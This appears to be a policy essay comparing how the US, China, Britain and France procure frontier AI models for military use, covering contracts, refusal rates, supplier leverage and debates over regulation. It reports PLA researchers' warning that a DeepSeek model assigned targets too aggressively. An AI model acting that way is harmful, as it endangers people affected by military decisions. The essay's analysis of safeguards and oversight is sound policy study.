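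On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring eight companies' technology onto Level 6 and Level 7 systems for "lawful operational use": Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement named seven companies and that Oracle joined later the same day. The Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop whether all eight already had security approval. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth that Congress had received no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful" standard. She also asked why the department had picked Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model to the public.

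Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so a developer cannot serve them from its usual data centres. Someone has to load each version of the model onto approved machines inside the network. That is one reason the Pentagon wants the developers' engineers close by.

Use has grown quickly, at least on unclassified systems. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil, a Level 5 system, in its first five months, and the Pentagon said they had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". The agent count probably includes some very simple tools. One official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that they could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox. The official estimated that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home. This is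 only one person's estimate, but it is a reason not to measure success by the number of users.

### Models that refuse less

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines to carry out, and it depends heavily on what testers ask. Developers train public models to decline dangerous requests, such as those for instructions on making a bomb, and many add separate filters that block harmful questions or answers. These safeguards can also block an analyst who needs to know how much damage a bomb would do to a runway.

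Developers offer governments special versions of their models. Anthropic included its Claude Gov models in its 2025 Pentagon agreement. When it introduced them that June, it said they refused less when handling classified material and were better at defence documents, important foreign languages and cybersecurity data. OpenAI offered custom models to national security customers "on a limited basis". These versions usually start from the same underlying model as the public one. The developer then trains the model further on examples from military work, adjusts the filters and gives it different standing instructions.

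A lower refusal rate can be an improvement, as when a model stops refusing to help with a routine intelligence report, but it can also mean that the developer has removed a safeguard. The rate alone does not show which has happened, so a promised rate would mean little unless the buyer and developer first agreed on the test requests.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The phrase appears in a version of the contract numbered P00003. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the released text was a draft. OpenAI says it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it.

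It is unclear whether the text The Intercept received was the signed version. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. This may have been an honest mistake, since the Pentagon's contract records are often poor. Either way, OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so there is little doubt that the military wanted it.

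The request matters because a model's refusal stops a task immediately. Contractual usage limits, the conditions a developer sets on how customers may use its model, can't do this, and the developer can enforce them only if it learns of a breach, which is difficult on a secret network. If the developer trains most of the refusals away, it has to rely on the contract and the military's own rules.

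### Who needs whom

The Pentagon has very little financial leverage over the developers. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $10 billion in June 2025, up from $5.5 billion the previous December, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. If the Pentagon paid the contract's full $200 million over two years, it would add about 1% to OpenAI's revenue at that rate. The Pentagon committed $2 million, which OpenAI took in every two hours or less.

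The developers were clearly not seeking quick money from the government, although revenue is not profit and a production contract could be much larger. GSA (2025), the government's central purchasing agency, announced in August 2025 that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. A year later such introductory offers were expiring, and GSA had arranged discounted pay-by-use access to ChatGPT.

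A developer can threaten to leave or to withhold its next model. Doing so would take away a tool that military staff had built their work around, and the developer would lose almost no income. But the threat depends on the military having few alternatives, so it weakens once a rival agrees to the Pentagon's terms.

Cancelling a $2 million contract would do little harm to a company of this size, but the Pentagon can damage the rest of its business. It can exclude the company's products by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Other customers that do defence work may then drop the products as a precaution. The Pentagon used this power against Anthropic in early 2026 after a dispute over limits on how its models could be used, and the company sued. The President might also invoke the Defense Production Act to make a developer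 put military orders first, though Congress wrote that law with factories in mind, and it is unclear how far it could force a developer to alter a model.

The Pentagon can also use agreements with some suppliers to put pressure on others. Warren cited a report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its objections. Terms seem to have shifted in the Pentagon's favour. In June 2025 OpenAI said its policies prohibited using its tools to develop or use weapons. By September 2026 it cited narrower limits from its signed agreement, which barred mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon obtained this while paying very little, which suggests that access to the military and fear of exclusion matter more to suppliers than the contract itself.

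### Clouds, integrators and dependence on one supplier

Military staff often reach a model through other companies' products. A cloud provider supplies the approved data centres. An integrator such as Palantir builds the software around the model, connects it to military data, controls who may see what, and designs the interface officers use. The Chief Digital and AI Office was already supplying models through the Maven Smart System, the Advana data platform and a service from the company Ask Sage when it announced the four agreements (CDAO, 2025).

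Anthropic got onto the classified networks through Palantir, and for a while it was the only frontier developer there. Michael has since called it a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", even without the dispute, because the supplier could, for example, fall behind its competitors. The dispute showed a more urgent danger, that the military might still depend on a model after banning it. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had banned it.

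Michael told reporters that by 10 September 2026, roughly six months after the ban, about 90% of classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, and that he expected to finish that month. He also said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either, though he is not impartial. If his figures are right, a frontier developer that withdraws can disrupt the Pentagon's classified work for about six months but cannot stop it.

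Palantir's systems switched models months earlier than the rest. An integrator such as Palantir can probably switch faster because it can change the connection once for all its users, although it still has to test how the new model behaves. This makes the model developers easier to replace. It also makes Palantir harder to replace, because an office that wanted to leave Palantir's Maven system would have to rebuild its data links and retrain its staff, whichever model it used.

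The May agreements reduce the risk, but by less than one might expect from eight companies, because only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI had well-known frontier models of their own to offer. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are included mainly as cloud providers, and Google is both a cloud provider and a developer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that having several models would also help staff learn the models' weaknesses by comparing their answers.

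Nvidia and Reflection offer the Pentagon a different safeguard: open models, which Michael said he wanted as well as proprietary ones. Once the military has a copy of an open model, the developer cannot take it back, and the military can retrain it, including to refuse fewer requests. The military would still depend on someone else to build the next model.

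## How China, Britain, France and other countries divide the work

The Pentagon has to bargain with frontier developers, but those developers are American and subject to American law, an advantage most governments lack. Countries differ in who trains their best models, who pays, how the armed forces get the models and who can refuse to supply them.

### China: a state that advertises for suppliers

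China draws civilian companies and universities into military technology through a policy called military-civil fusion, which people often picture as the state simply ordering companies to work for the army. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping started with nearly the opposite idea, encouraging state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to defence policy, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Beijing wants the armed forces to benefit from civilian technology and its inefficient state arms companies to face some competition.

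Little came of this for decades, and state conglomerates dominated defence orders. In 2016 Beijing published a list of sectors where it wanted private firms to contribute, but red tape and corruption still hinder them, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US*. Beijing's long effort to persuade companies to bid suggests that it cannot get whatever it wants by giving orders.

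China's most capable models come from commercial laboratories such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, not from the government, as McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* points out. Companies also pay for most of the work. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) puts AI investment by private firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance at tens of billions of dollars, and describes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups. The government is also pooling computing power from public and private data centres, and cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen have backed AI laboratories of their own. RAND judges that this support has made the industry more competitive, although officials have wasted some of it by allocating chips badly.

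The older state laboratories mostly build military tools. The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs institutes that work on robotics, computer vision and sensors. Seven universities with close military ties, nicknamed the Seven Sons of National Defence, work on drones, guided munitions and command systems.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) finds many of its AI suppliers by publishing requests for proposals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of these requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. The requests are surprisingly frank about what the PLA wants, including deepfake generators, tools to detect American ships and submarines, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers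 think the PLA gives so much detail to reach companies that have never worked for the military. The Pentagon, by contrast, made a vague request to a few famous companies in 2025.

### Who wins the PLA's contracts

To find out who gets this work, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded over the same two years. They used keyword searches and language models to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including robots, virtual-reality training and data processing. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract.

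The researchers then sorted the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts by what each disclosed about its ownership. The table shows the results. The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate based on the study's averages, and the money figures cover only contracts with a published value.

| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts won | Total value | Average value |
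|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

Companies that reported no state ownership made up 72% of the repeat winners. They won just under half of the contracts but 26% of the money, while state-owned companies received 63%. Eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The electronics conglomerate CETC won 90 contracts. iFlytek Digital, which works on speech processing and translation, was the only company outside the state sector to win at least 20.

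In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), the policy analyst Charles Sun applies the figure of "close to three-quarters" to all winners of AI contracts, but the researchers never classified the 1,222 organisations that won only once.

Not all of these companies are private in the American sense. The study relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, and the researchers expect that many have informal or hidden ties to the state. Sichuan Tengden counts as a non-state company, although two regional governments have invested heavily in it. It sold the PLA a complete combat drone, the TB-001, in a market that state arms makers had controlled almost entirely.

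McFaul and colleagues also found that non-state companies won 61% of the contracts they bid for, nearly the same as the 63% for state-owned companies. They cautiously interpret this as a sign of real competition. The evidence is weak because the notices list only the three best bids and the comparison leaves out companies that never won or won only once. Those companies were probably mostly small private firms, in which case the private sector as a whole wins a much smaller share of its bids. The data also exclude secret contracts, where state companies probably have a larger share.

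Chinese companies seem to bid for military AI contracts for ordinary commercial reasons. A small public contract can lead to larger, unadvertised ones with better profit margins, and registered military suppliers can get subsidies. Universities also take part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won a contract to develop a maritime "kill web", a network linking sensors to weapons, six days after publishing the idea, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

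### Can a Chinese developer refuse?

For language models, the private share looks larger. Private companies won most of the PLA's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. These companies are integrators, like Palantir in the United States. DataExa, a software company in Xiamen, has worked for China's central bank and the telephone company China Mobile. In March 2026, DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of the AI agent OpenClaw, according to China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*.

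DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, so an integrator can download a model and install it on a military network without DeepSeek's involvement or anyone's permission. Most leading Chinese developers also publish their weights, and they have good commercial reasons to do so. Openness has cost them revenue but won them users and trust abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). It also lets factories and logistics companies use AI cheaply, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) explains.

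In 2025 Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths, and another wanted one to command a group of unmanned vehicles. The PLA also has other suppliers. In October 2024 it asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, and in 2026 it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

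The PLA can use China's best published models without ordering developers to cooperate. But a developer probably could not refuse a direct request. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have fought the military in court, as Anthropic did in the United States.

There is little public evidence of private dealings between Chinese AI companies and the military. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. IANS reported that two Republican-chaired committees of the US House of Representatives had found that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

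Like other buyers, the PLA sometimes deals with dishonest suppliers. Shanxi 100 Trust, a company with 266 employees in China's coal belt, had clearance for secret projects and held some of the PLA's largest DeepSeek contracts. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year because it had submitted false documents in a bid. Sun argues that the army wants AI faster than honest suppliers can provide it, which rewards companies that exaggerate. One case cannot prove this, but it is a good reason not to measure military strength by counting contracts. Some PLA researchers have also warned that a DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively, and that tests of such systems by others used samples too small to trust.

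The Chinese military also depends on American companies that never agreed to serve it. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States bars companies from selling to China, to run research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that other military researchers have used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). A developer can do little to enforce its usage limits against a user who has no contract with it and hides their identity.

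### Control at the border

The Chinese state uses its power more openly when technology is about to leave the country. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI-agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the sale on security grounds and had it reversed.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed a broader system that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to ChinaTalk's analysis, a model's core technology would come under licensing if the model met any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters (weights), or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount, but four had passed two trillion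 parameters.

China's draft rules would ban exports of AI agents designed for national defence and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure, possibly with automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ministries allowed a month for comments, but companies had to start registering exports immediately.

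Officials said they wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The rules would also let the state influence when and on what terms a developer takes its best model abroad, without paying for the model. A developer that wants foreign customers would have one more reason to maintain good relations with Beijing.

### Britain: expertise under foreign ownership

Britain is home to one of the world's best AI laboratories, DeepMind, but Google has owned it since 2014. Britain did not tighten its takeover rules until 2022, when it began requiring buyers of companies in 17 sensitive fields, including AI, to notify the government in advance. Alphabet, Google's parent company, pays for the most capable models that British researchers help to build, and Google decides who may use them.

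When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use its technology for weapons or surveillance. Google later integrated DeepMind more closely into the rest of the company, and in 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind staff signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts, and in 2025 it dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. British ministers could have objected to Google's policy before or after the change, but the government had no shareholder vote.

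Britain's Ministry of Defence does not train frontier models. Government scientists at its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) do research and test equipment for the armed forces. UK Defence Innovation, which the ministry launched in July 2025 with a protected budget of £400 million, looks for useful technology in outside companies and pays to develop it. It combined several smaller innovation bodies that companies had found confusing. The Defence AI Centre helps the armed forces adopt AI and share what they learn.

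Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is modelled on DARPA. Parliament created it in 2022, and the government gave it an initial £800 million. Its programme directors have much the same freedom as DARPA's managers, but ARIA answers to the science department and has no military service waiting to buy the results. It set aside £59 million for research into mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely, and £42 million for attempts to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold. ARIA can fund ideas that companies neglect, but it does not have enough money to train a model that could compete with theirs.

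The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is also part of the science department. It is not a regulator and has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so it depends on access that developers agree to give and can withdraw. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute, told it to concentrate on security, and announced that it would work with Dstl. The institute gives Britain inside knowledge of models it does not own, an advantage few other countries have.

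Britain also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These are statements of intent rather than purchases. The OpenAI memorandum mentions defence and security among the areas where the government might use the company's models, but it does not oblige the company to supply anything.

The British military's larger commitments are to cloud providers and integrators. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for secure cloud services and, without a competition, gave Palantir a £240 million contract for data analysis. The Pentagon also uses both companies and others like them, but it can at least appeal to Congress or the President if one of them lets it down.

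A foreign customer can also lose access because of the supplier's government, even when the supplier is willing to serve it. KSL reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, a category that includes British officers and other allies, from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited national security and later lifted the restrictions.

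### France: a supplier at home

France set up its military AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024. An instruction from the Ministry of the Armed Forces makes its director answer to the defence minister through an executive committee, which the minister chairs. The head of the armed forces and the head of arms procurement are permanent members. The people who would use and buy the technology therefore help set the strategy from the start. This should make the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and a military purchase, less of a problem than it is in the United States, but it is too early to say whether it does.

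AMIAD also builds AI tools itself and deploys them across the forces, according to *Innovation AMIAD, une agence clé pour l'IA de défense*, published by the AASSDN, an association of former French intelligence staff. The agency has its own classified supercomputer, Asgard. It does not try to train a rival to the leading general-purpose models, and relies for those on Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 by former DeepMind and Meta researchers.

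The French Ministry of the Armed Forces and Mistral began their partnership with a memorandum of understanding, signed at an event in March 2025. At the same event, the ministry announced €15 million for a defence institute at the École polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris, and a programme to develop robots that work in packs. The ministry and Mistral reached a three-year framework agreement on 16 December 2025, which the ministry announced in January 2026, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision-making*.

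The agreement lets the armed forces and the ministry's departments use Mistral's models, software and services. It also covers the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal*. The commission designs France's nuclear warheads and does civilian research, so the government evidently trusts Mistral with sensitive customers. The ministry can run the software on its own premises, according to Tech Newsday's *France taps Mistral AI for sovereign defence AI rollout* (2026). Because this is a framework agreement, it sets the terms for later orders. Like the Pentagon's $200 million ceilings, it doesn't show how much the military has bought.

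Mistral and AMIAD also do joint research on robotics, models that handle images as well as text, and AI that runs inside equipment, according to Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026). France also uses its traditional arms suppliers. Janes reported that Airbus is working with AMIAD and the procurement agency to add AI to information systems it already supplies.

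### What a domestic supplier is worth

Any open model running on the French military's own computers would give it some of the same protection, because no supplier could withdraw the model. A domestic supplier adds engineers who can get security clearance, some influence over what the company develops next, and a good chance of receiving the next version. The French government can block a foreign takeover of a company that makes sensitive technology. Under a 2023 law, it can also order suppliers to put military needs first. This power is much like the one in the US Defense Production Act, and neither has been tested on AI models.

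French ministries that rely on Mistral give up some capability in exchange for this control. The best models on the market are American, the best open ones are Chinese, and Mistral's are weaker than both. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in its 2025 funding round, roughly what Meta spends on buildings and equipment in a week. Clever engineering can make up for part of this funding gap, but surely not all of it.

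Using a weaker model matters more for some jobs than for others. An officer who needs a summary of forty reports may hardly notice the difference, especially if the weaker model can read secret files and the stronger one cannot. In cyber defence it could matter a lot, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. France could use foreign models for some work and keep Mistral for tasks where losing access to a foreign model would be dangerous, but it would then have to pay for two sets of systems and train people on both.

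Even the French arrangement depends partly on American companies. Mistral has trained its models on Nvidia chips, and the American company HPE built Asgard with the French telecoms firm Orange. Washington could restrict this hardware, as it has for China. Chinese integrators have responded by building on Huawei's chips, and Sun thinks this may now be an unofficial condition for winning state contracts. Because the Chinese government influences who gets those chips, the companies have become more dependent on it. American export controls may therefore have increased Beijing's control over private firms, which had been weaker than outsiders assumed.

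The table compares the four countries.

| Country | Who trains its best models | Who pays | How the military gets models | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | American companies | Mostly private investors | Negotiated agreements, often through cloud providers and integrators | The developer, at the risk of exclusion |
| China | Chinese companies | Mostly the companies, with state funds and computing | Contractors adapt open models | Nobody, once a model is public; a developer probably could not refuse a direct request |
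| Britain | Google DeepMind, under American ownership | Alphabet | Contracts with mainly American suppliers | The supplier or the US government |
| France | Mistral | Mostly private investors | A framework agreement run by AMIAD | Mistral, within limits set by French law; the US government could restrict chips |

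## The case for market-led development

Leaving AI development mostly to private competition has been official US policy since July 2025, when the Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". In March 2026 the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the laws it wanted Congress to pass. The administration opposed any new federal body with power to write AI rules. It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in the industries they already know, and companies to lead on technical standards.

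Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs a council that advises Trump on technology. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has been the main advocate of market-led development in Congress. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, has supplied much of the theory behind it.

### Innovation without permission

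Thierer (2014) argued in *Permissionless Innovation* that inventors should not need official approval before they release something new, unless someone makes a compelling case that the invention will seriously harm society. This places the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, whereas the precautionary principle, which Thierer opposes, requires inventors to show that their work is harmless.

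One of Thierer's examples is the internet, which the US government kept closed to commercial use until 1989. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that it was illegal to send e-mail for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's government-run predecessor. Thierer accepts that the officials meant well, but thinks they could not imagine what businesses would do with the network. The example supports his case a little less than he suggests, because DARPA had paid to build the network.

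One argument for permissionless innovation is that regulators know less than developers and learn more slowly. Developers work with their models every day, while officials find out about them later, and the models change faster than an agency can write rules. If so, many rules will be written for models that hardly anyone still uses, and an agency that has to approve each release will delay useful products while it learns what they do. In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a testing body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

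Several American bills use the usual legal definition of a frontier model, which covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A law with this threshold would not have covered any Chinese model released by October 2026, although the best ones were only months behind their American rivals.

Critics answer that if officials know too little, developers should have to tell them more. Developers don't fully understand their own models either, and the White House concedes in the Action Plan that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. Supporters of market-led development can reply that a duty to disclose is much lighter than a duty to get approval, and some of them would accept a duty to disclose. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that Congress could consider new transparency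 requirements. He also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models, to oversee frontier safety, with more authority and money if necessary. This large concession puts him closer to moderate supporters of regulation than his slogans suggest.

### Learning from mistakes

Thierer's second argument, taken from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is that allowing experiments and correcting the mistakes is safer than forbidding anything unproven. Nobody can predict all the effects of a new technology, so people find out by trying it, noticing the harm and fixing it. A society that forbids anything unproven stops learning and keeps its old dangers, including those that the new technology would have reduced.

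The hardest objection to market-led development is that some harms cannot be undone. Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating is reasonable when that evidence would be a few early accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice. It is much less reasonable when the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe, such as the release of a new virus made with a model's help. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published its weights, which the Action Plan encourages them to do.

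Supporters have three replies. First, Wildavsky argued that caution harms people too. The death of a patient whose drug arrived five years late also can't be undone, but nobody blames the regulator because nobody knows which patient it was. Second, Thierer's rule has an exception for serious harm, so it does not require waiting for a disaster. Third, the government can guard against particular dangers without licensing every model. The Action Plan, for example, has sections on biosecurity and on testing frontier models for national security risks.

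These are good replies to a general licensing system but weaker ones to a duty to test. Thierer's exception is useful only if somebody can discover that a model is dangerous before its release, and the person best placed to do so works for the company that wants to sell it. The exception also leaves open how much evidence is enough. *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), an essay on Technology Liberation Front, a blog on Thierer's side of the debate, admitted that neither camp had found a widely shared definition of technological harm.

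Sacks may already have conceded that one danger meets the test, because he described Anthropic's Mythos model as being at the level of a cyber weapon, and a government would not normally leave the release of such a weapon to its manufacturer. He made the comparison in the same June 2026 interview in which he said there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

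### Paperwork and incumbents

Rules can also reduce competition by favouring large firms, and Thierer quotes the line "paperwork favors the powerful". Much of the cost of complying with a regulation is the same for a small firm as for a large one, because both need lawyers, documents and audits, but a large firm can spread that cost over far more sales. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 20% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 million, but 0.01% for a company with sales of $20 billion. Heavy rules will therefore drive out small companies first and leave the market to large ones.

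Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small firms, and most recent bills on frontier models do. Their main duties start at $500 million of annual revenue. Thierer's side can reply that large developers may pass the paperwork on to their customers, and that a later legislature may lower the threshold. That could happen, but a company that can pay for 10²⁶ operations is not a struggling start-up. The argument is much stronger against laws that cover everyone who uses AI. Colorado passed one in 2024, and its governor, Jared Polis, complained that it created a complex regime for "all developers and deployers of AI". The state delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter one that relies on notices to the public.

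A related argument is that regulation will tend to protect established companies, a result economists call regulatory capture. Officials need expert help to write the rules, and these companies have the most experts and lobbyists. They would also gain from rules that keep out new rivals. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He said the company was to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

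Many incumbents, however, lobby for fewer rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX talked to Trump about a plan for an industry-funded regulator and stalled it, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Sacks's venture firm owns stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation.

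A supporter of Sacks could fairly reply that the two kinds of lobbying have different effects. A company that defeats a rule leaves the market open to newcomers, while a company that shapes a licensing system may keep them out for decades. But the motives of a rule's backers do not show whether the rule is good. A more useful test is whether a newcomer could comply with it. A queue for government approval might well keep small firms out, but requiring the richest developers to publish a safety plan would not.

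### Fifty rulebooks and the laws that already exist

AI companies sell the same model in every state. If each state writes its own rules, which supporters of a single national rulebook call a "patchwork", a company must learn and follow all of them, and some will conflict. On 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, gave the example of online safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). One national rulebook would therefore give the public similar protection for less money.

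The patchwork of state AI laws looks much smaller when measured by laws enacted rather than bills proposed. Thierer warned Congress about more than 1,000 pending state bills. Schruers's association counted 1,134 in 2025, but states enacted only 131 of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster use of AI, so the figure is a poor measure of the cost of complying with different laws.

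Another objection is that states regulate AI because Congress has not. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that she generally dislikes patchworks of state laws. But she thought states had to keep their powers until a strong federal law existed, because technology companies have a poor record of regulating themselves.

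In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer replies that the largest states end up governing everyone, which he calls the "Sacramento Effect". A company will usually follow the strictest big state rather than build a separate product for it, so Californian legislators make rules for Texans who cannot vote them out. This is a serious point about democracy, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about cost, because a company that follows California everywhere has one demanding rulebook to obey rather than fifty.

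Supporters add that most AI harms are already illegal. Laws against fraud, discrimination and dangerous products apply whatever tool the offender uses, and Thierer cites the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer and anti-discrimination laws covered AI. He argues that new laws would mostly repeat old ones, so governments should punish harmful uses and leave development alone. In September 2026, Sacks argued that product liability and the risk of losing customers already give developers reason to be careful, and that a company worried about its own models can slow down without the federal government's permission (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026).

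Lawsuits work less well for the largest harms, because courts act after the damage, victims have to prove what went wrong inside a secret system, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The administration also wants to limit the liability that this argument relies on. In its framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models to break the law. It also warned against "open-ended liability" in rules to protect children. This can reasonably be defended on the grounds that carmakers are not punished when a robber escapes in one of their cars, though carmakers still have to meet safety standards before they sell a car.

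### Military strength, and two kinds of supporter

The last argument is that the armed forces depend on commercial models, so regulation that slows the companies building them will leave the military with worse models later. On this view, light regulation is part of national defence, especially if the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, as Sacks claimed in June.

However, an army needs reliable models as well as rapid development. In its Action Plan, the White House warned that today's models are hard to use where lives are at stake because they are unpredictable, and it proposed DARPA-led research into how models work and how to control them. The Pentagon can also refuse to buy unreliable models, which could in principle enforce standards without regulation. But that depends on the Pentagon testing carefully and being willing to wait, and it has been cutting its testing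 while hurrying to adopt AI.

This argument also divides supporters of market-led policy. Nationalists see light regulation as a way to strengthen the country, and want the state to be a large and forceful customer. The Action Plan calls for the military to adopt AI "aggressively" and proposes agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to companies' computers in a national emergency. These are hardly free-market proposals, although the plan also criticises red tape.

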